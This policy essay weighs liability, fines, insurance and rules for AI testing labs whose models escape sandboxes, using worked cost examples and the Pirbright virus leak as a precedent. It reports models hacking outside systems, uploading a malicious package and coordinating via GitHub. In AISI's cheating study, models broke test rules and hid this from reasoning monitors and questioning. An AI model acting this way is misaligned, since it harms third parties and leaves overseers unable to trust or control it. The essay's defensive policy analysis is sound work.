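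Penalties imposed by courts cost money to administer only after harm has happened, while government standards require paying inspectors every year. But Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits consume a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. Inspection should also be relatively cheap for AI testing because there are so few frontier developers.

The effect of penalties also depends on the form of liability. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing, however many tests it runs. Suppose one developer runs 10,000 hacking tests a year and another runs 100,000, both with the same reasonable care. The second creates about ten times as much remaining risk, but negligence gives neither a reason to run fewer tests. Strict liability would make both pay for escapes that care did not prevent, so each would have to consider whether additional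 tests were worth the added liability.

Together, these factors favour liability for ordinary losses that victims notice and can trace, and regulation for catastrophes and for intrusions that nobody outside the developer detects.

### Why a government might use both

In Shavell's model, combining a standard with liability is usually best. The standard sets a minimum, and the threat of lawsuits makes the most dangerous companies do more. The regulator can then set the standard lower than it would without liability. But if those companies are unlikely to be sued, or could pay for only a small part of the harm, the threat is too weak to change what they do, and safety depends on the standard alone.

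Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, made a similar recommendation for a different reason, which applies even to a company that can pay in full and is sure to be sued. They considered a company that faces negligence claims but doesn't know how much care a court will require. Extra care makes an accident less likely or less severe, and it also makes a court less likely to find the company negligent.

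If a company has a good idea of what a court will expect, a little extra care can greatly reduce its chance of losing, so it may take more care than is worthwhile. If it has very little idea, extra care barely changes that chance. It pays the full cost of the care but expects to escape liability for some accidents, so it takes too little. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a new technology with this second problem. AI testing is similar, because a developer today can only guess whether a court would expect an offline sandbox, live monitoring or a second sandbox around the first.

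A mandatory minimum corrects the second problem by ruling out the lowest levels of care. Kolstad and colleagues also found that the minimum should be lower than the ideal level of care, because the fear of lawsuits will push companies above the minimum. If companies are already overcautious, a minimum makes matters worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, later showed that the argument needs one more mild assumption.

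For ordinary intrusions, this supports a modest standard, such as checking connections and stopping after a serious alert, with liability on top. It would be a mistake to weaken isolation rules for the most capable models in the same way, because Kolstad and colleagues left bankruptcy out of their model, and the possibility of bankruptcy makes liability a weak deterrent against catastrophe.

### A worked example

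Suppose, using invented figures, that better containment costs a developer $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an escape from 10% to 2%. Out of every 100 escapes, 99 do $10 million of harm each and one does $20 billion.

The average harm from an escape is 0.99 × $10 million + 0.01 × $20 billion, or $209.9 million. Cutting the chance of an escape by eight percentage points therefore saves society 0.08 × $209.9 million, or about $16.8 million a year. This is $6.8 million more than the containment costs, so the measure is worthwhile.

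If the developer can pay at most $1 billion, its average bill for an escape is $19.9 million (0.99 × $10 million + 0.01 × $1 billion), even if every victim sues and wins. Better containment would save it about $1.6 million a year and cost $10 million, so it would not invest.

A fixed fine could change that decision. If half of all escapes are detected and each detected escape brings a fine of $250 million, better containment saves a developer 0.08 × 0.5 × $250 million, or $10 million a year, in expected fines. That equals the cost of the containment, so the compensation the developer also avoids makes the investment worthwhile. The last row of the table assumes that the state could collect no fine from a developer already bankrupted by a catastrophe.

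| Who bears the cost | Average cost of an escape | Yearly saving from better containment | Worth $10 million a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $209.9 million | $16.8 million | Yes |
| Developer, if every escape is detected | $19.9 million | $1.6 million | No |
| Developer, if half are detected | $10.0 million | $0.8 million | No |
| Developer, if half are detected and each brings a $250 million fine | $133.7 million | $10.7 million | Yes |

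The result depends heavily on the chance of a catastrophe. If only 1 escape in 1,000 did $20 billion of harm, better containment would save society about $2.4 million a year, too little to justify its cost. It would break even if about 1 escape in 174 did that much harm. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the real figure, which is also the difficulty with Weil's proposal to charge for catastrophes that did not happen. A legislature setting a fixed fine would have to make the estimate once, while under Weil's proposal a jury would have to make it in every case.

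The example also leaves out the developer's reputation. The developer would invest in containment without a fine if every escape became public and cost it roughly $105 million more in lost business. Developers sometimes accept costs that no fine has imposed on them. Sellers (2026) writes in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that in November Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. But reputational damage, like a fine, deters developers only if people find out about escapes.

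### How current fines compare

California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low to matter in this example. Even if the state could impose it for every detected escape, better containment would save the developer only $40,000 a year in fines. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow $1 million per violation per day, so a violation would have to last 250 days to bring a $250 million fine. The EU's limit of 3% of turnover would allow a fine of that size for any company with a turnover above about $8.3 billion.

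Besides the size of the fines, another problem is that under these laws an escape may bring no fine at all, whereas the example assumes a fine for every detected escape.

A fine for every escape would face its own legal challenge in the United States, where the Constitution prohibits excessive fines. The developer could point out that 99 escapes in 100 do only $10 million of harm, a twenty-fifth of the fine. The government would have to argue that each of those escapes also carried a small chance of disaster. A fine that varied with the model's capabilities might be easier to defend, because an escape by a weak model is less likely to cause a disaster.

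### Who finds out about an escape

According to Shavell's 2008 article, liability has an advantage when victims naturally see how they were harmed, because the state can then rely on them to come forward. Hugging Face, which found the intrusion on its own systems, fits this description.

At least two of Anthropic's victims learned of the intrusions only because Anthropic chose to search its old test records.

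Even a victim that notices an intrusion may not be able to trace it. Claude got into some of these systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and reading credentials from an exposed debugging page. A security team that saw this would have had little reason to suspect a test by an AI company. A defender can also stop an attack without knowing who launched it. PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package, removed it automatically, and Anthropic told the registry's staff about the incident only after its July review.

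The usual remedy is to raise the penalty as detection becomes less likely. For example, if injurers pay for only one accident in two, doubling the damages restores the right incentive. But a company's wealth limits how large the penalty can be. In the worked example, the developer can pay at most $1 billion. If fewer than one escape in eight were detected, it would not invest in containment even if it had to pay that full amount for every detected escape.

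Outsiders may well detect fewer than one escape in eight. Of the organisations known to have suffered intrusions in 2026, only Hugging Face is publicly known to have discovered one without help from a developer or evaluator. If that pattern is typical, no fine a developer could pay would be large enough to make it invest in containment unless someone also checked inside the company for escapes.

### Whether heavy penalties would discourage searching

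The developer largely controls how thoroughly anyone searches its records, and a heavy fine gives it a reason not to look. If a fine of $250 million per incident had applied in July, the three incidents that Anthropic found within two days would have cost it $750 million. The fourth, which it found in August, would have brought the total to $1 billion. Lawyers for a company facing such fines might have advised it not to start the search.

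Disclosure carries a similar risk. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and California now includes that admission in its allegations against the company. Anthropic volunteered its findings when the law probably did not require a report and the fines were low. Its behaviour does not show what it would have done under heavier fines, but it is consistent with the worry that large penalties would make developers less open.

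One reply from supporters of penalties is to reduce the fine for a developer that finds and reports its own escape. In the worked example, a developer that never looks has a 50% chance of a $250 million fine for each escape, an expected fine of $125 million. If the fine for a self-reported escape is $120 million, a developer that can search cheaply does better by searching and reporting. It still faces nearly the same expected fine for each escape, so it has a reason to invest in containment. Shavell and his Harvard colleague Louis Kaplow set out the general argument in 1994.

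The reduction should apply only to the fine, and only if the developer told victims promptly. Victims would still need full compensation.

This solution also depends on outside detection. If outsiders detect only 5% of escapes, staying ignorant costs the developer an expected $12.5 million per escape. The fine for self-reporting would have to be even lower, too low to make better containment financially worthwhile. Restoring the original incentive would take a full fine of about $2.5 billion, more than the developer can pay. A system of fines would therefore need some of the rules it was meant to replace, such as those on monitoring, record-keeping and outside audits, to raise the chance of detection.

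Another reply is to penalise concealment separately. Suppose a developer that finds an escape would owe the full $250 million if it reported it, but would have an even chance of paying nothing if it stayed silent. An additional penalty of more than $250 million for concealment would make reporting cheaper on average. A daily fine could have the same effect over time. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's summary of the July FRONTIER Act, the daily maximum applies to failing to report critical safety incidents as well as failing to follow a framework, so the potential fine would grow for as long as the developer kept quiet.

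A penalty for concealing an escape applies only to developers that know about it, so it would not have revealed Anthropic's January incident any sooner. On its own, it could encourage developers to avoid finding out about escapes. A law could prevent this by also fining developers that fail to monitor their tests or keep complete records.

Whistleblowers can help when some employees know more than the company has admitted. California's SB 53 already protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a breach of the law or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Those protections may not cover an engineer who reports an ordinary sandbox leak, or one at an outside evaluator such as Irregular. A law on containment could protect both. Whistleblowers would have been more useful at OpenAI, where a team saw agents reach the internet in May, than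 at Anthropic, which says it did not know that the connection was open.

A government could also separate learning from punishment, as aviation does with confidential reporting systems. An engineer could report a near miss to a body that does not impose fines, and the developer would still be liable for any harm to outsiders.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurance could strengthen these incentives if insurers charged careless developers more. But in 2026, many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. Since January, a standard optional clause has let them exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies, which many businesses buy to cover claims by outsiders. According to the law firm Fenwick, the clause removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI.

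Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the exclusions define generative AI as any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including computer code. A model that writes and runs its own attack code during a test would easily fit that definition. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), said insurers were "moving very quickly to limit this exposure". Her firm, Lathrop GPM, reports that some insurers have introduced "absolute" exclusions, which remove all cover if the use or development of AI is involved.

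Other policies may still pay. Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises companies on insurance claims, lists several that could respond to AI losses:

- Cyber insurance may cover privacy and data claims, and sometimes the cost of interrupted business.
- Technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's technical services, may also cover privacy and data claims.
- Directors' and officers' insurance may cover investigations and investor lawsuits after a company overstates what its AI can do.

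Whether an insurance policy would pay after a failed test depends on its wording, and most insurers' policies do not mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported that this omission could lead to disputed claims. Fenwick compares this to the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers first left the risk unmentioned, then excluded it, and eventually sold separate policies for it.

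### Whether mandatory insurance would help

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that mandatory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can see how careful each customer is. In the paper's example, someone with $100,000 might cause $1 million of harm. Without insurance, reducing the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 to that person. With $500,000 of cover and a premium that reflects the risk, it is worth $500. If the insurer cannot see how careful a customer is, insurance usually weakens the incentive, because the customer pays the same premium either way and someone else pays for the accident.

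An insurer could observe containment better than many other kinds of care, because it could test the connection itself. The law should also stop developers from insuring against the fines. Some American jurisdictions already forbid insurance against punitive damages for a similar reason.

Mandatory insurance would do less to prevent catastrophes, because the law would have to require enormous cover. In the worked example, even if every escape led to a claim, the developer would need about $11.5 billion of cover before the saving on its premiums justified better containment. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

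If nobody sells the required insurance, a developer has to set aside enough of its own money or stop testing. Shavell recognised that such requirements can keep out companies whose work is worth the risk. In AI, they could also stop capability evaluations that alert the public to dangerous models. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) argues that the US government should help create a robust AI insurance market, mainly so that businesses adopt AI faster. Such a market would make mandatory insurance more practical, but could take years to develop.

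A smaller insurance requirement would have little effect on large developers, which can already pay for ordinary intrusions, but it would have more effect on outside evaluators. Suppose an evaluator has $2 million and an escape from its sandbox would do $10 million of harm. Without insurance, cutting the annual chance of an escape by eight percentage points saves the evaluator at most $160,000 a year. With $10 million of cover and a premium that reflects the state of its sandboxes, it saves $800,000 a year. The victim could also collect the full $10 million without showing that the developer shared the blame.

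## Whether stricter containment makes the tests less useful

Rules and penalties would both push testers to close off their sandboxes, but a closed sandbox can hide what a model can do. Suppose a model can break into a hospital's network only after downloading a publicly available attack tool. In an offline sandbox without the tool, the model fails, and the developer may release it with weak safeguards. A criminal then gives the model internet access, and it breaks into the network. Anthropic wrote in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The company was discussing tests of model behavior, but the point applies equally to capability tests.

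A test that is too open can harm people who never agreed to take part in it, as the 2026 incidents showed.

### The debate over internet access

Security firms have kept their sandboxes offline for a generation so that the malware they study cannot damage other computers. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 some specialists questioned whether this still makes sense for AI models. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, argued that testers have to get a model "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario", which may require controlled internet access. The company also says that real attackers rely on the internet.

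One of Irregular's own tests, the one in which models attacked a real company, weakens this argument. The task was to help a malicious employee steal data from a production database. The model had to research the company, find private keys, extract the data and avoid detection. Irregular had meant all of this to happen offline, so it evidently thought it could test at least one complex attack without the internet. In the vast majority of runs, the models did stay inside the simulation.

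Chris Canal, who runs the outside evaluator EquiStamp, warned in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* that letting a model loose on the internet "has a blast radius". Some observers thought AISI obviously should have kept its models offline, especially after the attack on Hugging Face. But Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, praised AISI's evaluation, according to *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI had published some of its prompts.

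AISI had given its agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a human attacker. It now hopes to keep its tests realistic with detailed network controls. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, AISI had tightened internet access by 1 October and changed how it designs evaluations.

Anthropic reached a similar position. Its offline rule for outside evaluators allows exceptions for tests that need the internet. In those cases, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted scope. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it assesses requests for internet access.

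Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper*, which Lahav co-wrote, offers a way to judge such requests. According to the paper, an evaluation should provide meaningful information about a risk, that information should justify the burden of getting it, and there should be no less burdensome evaluation that works equally well. The paper is about burdens on developers, such as computing power and delays, but a regulator could also count danger to outsiders as a burden. A tester asking for internet access would then have to explain what an offline test could not reveal.

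Offline tests can probably reveal a lot. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) described a simulated network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI published this result two months after tightening its internet controls, which suggests testers can still measure large differences between models without giving them unrestricted internet access.

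Internet access can also make test results less reliable. During the July incident at AISI, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another developer's model had left exposed. The runs were therefore no longer independent, so a success in a later run might have depended partly on work from an earlier one.

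### AISI's study of cheating

On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of how often models break the rules of its hacking tests. The study defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that a model takes as a shortcut to its goal. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, each with rules about how the model could get the flag, and nobody prompted the models to cheat.

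AISI used another AI model as a monitor to read each run's reasoning and actions. The researchers adjusted the monitor to reduce false alarms, then used cases of cheating that people had identified to estimate how many it missed. All five models attempted to cheat, at rates that The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists:

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
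|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum figures, because the monitor may have missed some attempts. They include failed attempts, and actions ranging from looking up an answer online to attacking the computer that runs the test. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and thinks training matters more.

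At these rates, a containment rule that relies on models obeying instructions would fail often. An evaluation can involve thousands of runs. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one attempt to cheat in just 20 runs is about 93% for GPT-5.6 Sol, or 1 − (1 − 0.126)^20, and about 80% for Claude Mythos Preview.

Most of those attempts would harm nobody, but a few could be serious. In one AISI test, a setup mistake made the task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure.

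Asking the model afterwards is not a reliable check either. Models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the violation in 40% of its own. GPT-5.6 Sol once considered whether an action would break the rules and then took a different forbidden action.

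The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, likewise warns testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Instructions are still worth requiring because they take little effort and may reduce the number of attempts to break containment. But the sandbox has to contain the model even when it doesn't follow them, and monitoring has to cover what the model does as well as what it writes.

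Blocking internet access can also make a score more accurate, because a model that cheats by finding the answer online may lack the skill being tested. This makes the trade-off between realism and safety less severe. AISI says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that checking for cheating delays AISI's own results.

### Options between an open and a closed sandbox

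Testers can put simulated internet services inside the sandbox, including copies of software tools, documentation, websites and mail servers. A model can then practise most of an attack without reaching anyone outside the test, but someone has to build the copies, and they go out of date.

Realistic targets can be expensive. Canal told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 could cost up to $2 million. When he raised the problem, one frontier developer suggested letting its model search the open internet for new flaws instead. That would save the developer money by moving the risk to whoever runs the vulnerable software.

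A model may also notice that it is in a simulation. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so the company is unsure how they would behave on real systems. Mistaking a real system for a simulation is more dangerous. Anthropic's internal research model reached the real internet and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. If testers routinely build convincing replicas, models will have more reason to make that mistake when a sandbox leaks.

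A sandbox can allow connections only to an approved list of sites, which gives the model current information and real software. But a listed site can hold the test's answers, as GitHub did for Kimi K3, or let the model contact strangers, as GitHub did at AISI. Allowing downloads but blocking posts, uploads and new accounts would have stopped much of what AISI's agents did on GitHub. It would also stop a test from measuring whether a model can manipulate people online, unless the test used simulated people or volunteers.

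A company can agree to let a model attack its real systems, much as businesses already hire people to look for weaknesses. This provides a realistic target, though the company will probably exclude its most sensitive systems and may be more alert than usual. The company also has to pay for backups and for staff to watch the test.

A client can only consent to tests of systems it controls, and it cannot permit attacks on outside providers such as Slack or Amazon, so testers still need network controls around a willing target. Xbow, whose AI agents look for security holes in clients' systems with their permission, told Axios about a lab test in which it had forgotten to turn on its guardrails. The agent stole credentials and used them to explore the target's Slack workspace and probe its Amazon cloud accounts.

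**Live human supervision.** Having a person watch runs and stop them if necessary reduces realism only a little, but it takes a lot of staff time. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 runs of 20 hours each, and one person can watch ten runs at once. Watching them all would take 2,000 hours. To finish within 72 hours, a typical deadline at Irregular, the evaluator would need about 28 people on duty at all times.

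Supervision is more practical if software watches every run and a person approves only unusual outgoing actions. An evaluator could run most of a test offline and save this supervision for a few runs with internet access. Those runs would show whether access changes the result, at much less risk than connecting every run.

### Who would bear the cost

A new rule would be hardest on outside evaluators that already have too little time. Canal told Axios that evaluators used to have about five weeks to test a model before release and now sometimes have five days. If checking the sandbox takes two days, that is about 6% of the longer period but 40% of the shorter one. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit, according to Axios. A law that requires more checks should also require developers to allow time for them.

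The checks can be cheap. AISI asked frontier models to look for weaknesses in a computing environment, and one found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. The computing cost was under £150 for that attack and under £1,000 for the whole project. Fixing the weaknesses and hiring security staff costs more. METR (2026), a nonprofit, increased its security spending after outsiders stole one of its access keys in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. Its initial search found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during its tests.

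Academic researchers could face costs out of proportion to the danger of their work. A rule covering everyone who runs a sandbox might apply to a student testing a weak open-weight model on beginner exercises. Basing the requirements on the model's capabilities would avoid this. Researchers who need the most capable models could share a government-funded test environment, so universities would not each have to build one.

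If compliance is too expensive for small evaluators, developers will depend on even fewer firms. Fewer evaluators would be easier to inspect, and a repair at one firm protects all its clients. But one mistake at Irregular affected four developers, and in early August the firm's spokesperson declined to say whether clients beyond the three then publicly known had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). A law should therefore require an evaluator that finds a containment flaw to promptly tell every affected client and the regulator.

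A developer that fears penalties might also test less. If it pays a fine for each escape, it can halve its expected fines by running half as many tests, which may cost less than building a better sandbox. It could instead replace difficult tests with easy ones. Either way, there would be fewer escapes, but the public would know less about the model.

Developers have their own reasons to keep testing, since an undetected ability can embarrass them or lead to lawsuits after release. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic resumed outside cyber tests of its unreleased models by the end of August, and AISI resumed most of its evaluations about two months after its incident. But neither faced a large fine for each escape. A government that introduces such fines should also require a minimum set of capability evaluations, and let an outside body decide whether they are difficult enough.

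### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Legal protection could encourage testers to continue despite the risk of an honest mistake. A partial precedent comes from computer security, where in 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy covers people who look for security flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. It fits AI evaluators poorly because they are studying the model and do not intend to test any outside server it breaks into.

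Criminal charges are also unlikely to be an evaluator's main worry, since the central offence under that Act requires intent. Fines and lawsuits are a greater risk, and independent researchers may lose access to a model if they break its terms of use. In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre proposed that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. The promise would protect a university team that studies a released model through the developer's website, but not from a lawsuit by an outsider whose computer the model damaged.

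The law could exempt testers from fines for a containment failure if they had met an approved standard, stopped the test promptly and told the victims. Victims should still receive compensation, as with the partial defence for developers.

The standard needs to be more precise than "common practice", because AISI might have been able to defend its decision to allow open internet access by pointing to what other testers did.

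Governments have begun to describe good practice, but not in a form that could easily support such a defence. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices, including notifying affected parties and checking containment before restarting agents, and leaves room for the technical details to change. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute hopes to develop practices that could inform formal standards, but is not trying to mandate requirements. An evaluator needs to know whether it qualifies for protection before accepting a job, so the conditions should be a short list that it can check and record before each run.

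Protection from fines would not stop a developer from dropping an evaluator that reports an embarrassing failure. A law could forbid developers from withdrawing access in retaliation for a good-faith report, or let a regulator assign evaluators as well as auditors.

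## What rules and penalties have achieved in other hazardous fields

Governments have barely begun to regulate AI tests, so most evidence about how well rules and penalties work comes from older fields. The closest comparison is laboratories that handle viruses, because they keep something dangerous in order to study it, and a leak can harm people who had no part in the work. Food processing, construction, aviation and nuclear power are less similar, but each has long experience with a tool that lawmakers now propose for AI.

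### How laboratories grade containment

American laboratories use four biosafety levels, each of which adds precautions to the one below.

| Level | Typical organism | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing and an ordinary workbench |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access; enclosed cabinets for work that creates droplets |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Air that flows inwards; cabinets for all work with the organism |
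| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or suits with their own air supply; filtered exhaust air; decontaminated waste |

Britain has a similar scale for human diseases and a separate one for animal diseases. According to the House of Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Sixth Report*, the precautions depend on the organism's properties, how severe the disease could be, and what countermeasures exist. A graded standard for AI sandboxes would work the same way, except that laboratories, unlike AI testers, usually know what they are handling before they choose the containment.

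For the most dangerous organisms, governments also require licences. In 2007 a British laboratory needed one from Defra, the agriculture ministry, to handle live foot-and-mouth virus. The licences were largely prescriptive, requiring laboratories to keep the air pressure lower inside than outside, filter all exhaust air, and treat everything that left the building.

### The escape at Pirbright

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out on farms near Pirbright in Surrey. The only two organisations in Britain with permission to handle the live virus shared a site at Pirbright. They were the Institute for Animal Health, a government-funded research body, and Merial, a vaccine company. In the *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, Spratt (2007) had "very little doubt" that the virus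 came from the site, but could not determine which of the two had released it.

The virus most likely leaked from the drains. Investigators found no fault in either laboratory's air pressure or filters that could explain the outbreak. Merial had grown two 6,000-litre batches of the virus in July and treated the waste with citric acid, which does not reliably kill all of it. Spratt calculated that even if the acid destroyed 99.99% of the virus left in the waste, about a billion infectious units would have entered the pipe. The pipe ran across the institute's land to a shared treatment plant, where caustic soda was supposed to kill the remaining virus.

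Defra's inspectors counted the pipe as part of the containment, but it leaked. A survey after the outbreak found misaligned joints, roots growing into the pipes and a manhole that could overflow. Heavy rain around 20 July may have brought the virus to the surface, and contractors' vehicles may then have carried it to a farm. Spratt thought this was the most likely explanation but warned that nobody had proved it.

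Nobody had taken clear responsibility for the drains. The institute, Merial and Defra had exchanged letters about replacing them since 2003 but made slow progress, partly because of the cost and a disagreement over how much of the pipe was Merial's responsibility. Merial's site director thought live virus was very likely entering the pipe, but the institute's safety officer did not know this. Anthropic and Irregular had a similar misunderstanding about who had closed the internet connection. Like OpenAI's package server, the drain was a permitted route out of a contained space and was less secure than the space itself.

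Defra had conflicting roles as regulator, because it licensed and inspected the institute but also paid for about 65% of the institute's work at Pirbright. It had reminded Merial in 2004 that the treated waste might still be infectious, yet its December 2006 inspection found the institute satisfactory overall. Checking the pipe with a camera would have been more useful than inspecting the paperwork again. A second agency inspected Merial's vaccine production, and the two agencies did not exchange reports.

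The penalties were too weak to make up for poor enforcement of the rules. In May 2008, BBC News' *Labs escape outbreak prosecution* reported that Surrey County Council would not prosecute anyone over the foot-and-mouth outbreak. The council could not prove which laboratory was responsible because the laboratories shared drains, according to Farmers Weekly's *No prosecutions over foot-and-mouth outbreak*. The maximum penalty was £5,000 or six months in prison. *Farmers' anger over foot and mouth fiasco*, from the trade body Craft Butchers, put the farming industry's losses at £100 million, 20,000 times the maximum fine.

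Rules and penalties were both weak at Pirbright, so the case cannot show which works better. It shows that a licence gives little protection unless someone independent tests the whole containment system, and that penalties can be impossible to impose when laboratories share a system. The council wanted the law to give one laboratory ultimate responsibility for any shared site. A law on AI tests could likewise give one party ultimate responsibility when a developer and an evaluator share a containment system.

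### What changed after the escape

The government required both laboratories to sterilise all waste inside the high-containment area, according to The Cattle Site's *Publication Of Reports Into Foot And Mouth Outbreak In Surrey* (2007). This was better than repairing the pipe alone, because a later leak would release only sterile waste. Since 2008 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has inspected the laboratories and enforced their licences, while Defra has continued to issue them. HSE's *Background on the regulation of specified animal pathogens* says that legal complexities prevented the government from also combining the laws on human and animal diseases.

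In November 2012 and January 2013, staff at the renamed Pirbright Institute overrode the automatic controls of a ventilation system that helped contain foot-and-mouth virus. They were studying how the disease passes between cattle, and the system would have disturbed the airflow in the experiment. They had not properly assessed the risk, and the air pressure failed to stay at the required level. 6 Pump Court's *Pascal Bates prosecutes Pirbright Institute for foot and mouth disease controls failures* (2014) describes the resulting case as the first prosecution under the 2008 licensing order.

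The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) prosecuted the Pirbright Institute even though no virus had escaped. The institute pleaded guilty to eight breaches and had to pay a £22,350 fine and £50,000 in costs, according to Farmers Weekly's *Pirbright fined for foot-and-mouth trial failings*. An HSE inspector credited the multiple layers of protection with keeping the virus in.

The Pirbright Institute was fined for weak containment, the kind of penalty that some people want for AI tests. Staff had weakened containment because it was interfering with the experiment, a motive an AI tester would find familiar. The institute says it reported the breaches as soon as it knew of them. But no alarm had warned staff of the November breach, which emerged only when the Health and Safety Executive investigated the one in January. The fine was too small to show whether a much larger one would have made staff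 more careful or less willing to report breaches.

### Who could recover their losses

Two of the leading English cases on who can sue after an escape also arose from Pirbright. In *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), cattle auctioneers in Surrey sued over an earlier outbreak that had disrupted their business. The judge, John Widgery, noted that if they could sue, so might hauliers, dairies and sellers of cattle feed, since an escape "can foreseeably affect almost all businesses in that area". He rejected the claim, holding that the institute owed a duty of care to people whose animals or other property the virus might directly damage, and that the auctioneers had lost only income.

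After the 2007 outbreak, 14 farmers sued the institute, Merial and Defra. Seven had lost animals when officials slaughtered infected or suspect herds. The institute and Merial offered to accept joint and several liability, and later paid these seven everything they claimed without admitting liability, according to a later ruling on costs (Tugendhat (2009), in *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors*). These farmers were compensated even though uncertainty about whose virus had escaped blocked a criminal case.

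The other seven farmers, whose animals had not been slaughtered, received nothing. They had lost sales and had to keep feeding animals they could not sell because the government had banned the movement of livestock across Great Britain. The judge dismissed their claims even though he assumed, for the sake of argument, that negligence had caused the leak. Old Square Chambers, whose barristers represented the institute, explains his reasoning in *D Pride & Partners (a firm) & ors v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009). Most of the losses were purely financial. Some, such as animals growing too fat to sell at their best price, might have counted as physical damage, but the government's restrictions had caused it, not the virus. The same limits applied to the farmers' claims in nuisance and under *Rylands v Fletcher*.

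Suppose a model under test damages a cloud company's servers and the company shuts them down for a week. If a court accepts that damaged data are damaged property, the company is in a similar position to the farmers whose animals were slaughtered. The thousands of businesses that rely on the servers are like the other farmers, and in England they would probably recover nothing. The developer would then pay for only part of the harm, even if it were rich and every victim sued. Shavell's simple model leaves out this gap because it assumes that an injurer who loses a lawsuit pays for all the harm, up to what it can afford.

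A legislature could let these businesses sue, but Widgery's worry that the claims would have no clear limit is reasonable, and lawsuits are expensive. The seven farmers who won a full settlement put their legal costs at about £430,000. A fine that reflected the wider losses would give the developer an incentive to prevent them without thousands of separate claims, though it would not compensate the businesses.

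### Evidence on company-written plans

Coglianese and Lazer studied management-based rules, including the system that American meat and poultry processors have had to follow since the late 1990s. A processor lists every stage of production, identifies the points where it can control contamination, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It must then monitor those points, correct failures and keep records. Inspectors can read the plan and records and take their own samples. An AI developer could treat a sandbox's network connection as a control point.

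Coglianese and Lazer conclude that this approach can work well when companies differ and the regulator struggles to monitor results. They also warn that "good management" is ambiguous, so the regulator has to be closely involved in how companies plan and act. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum recommend the same approach for AI, which they consider too varied for fixed rules. Their argument is strong for AI as a whole but weaker for containment, since all offline sandboxes need the same check.

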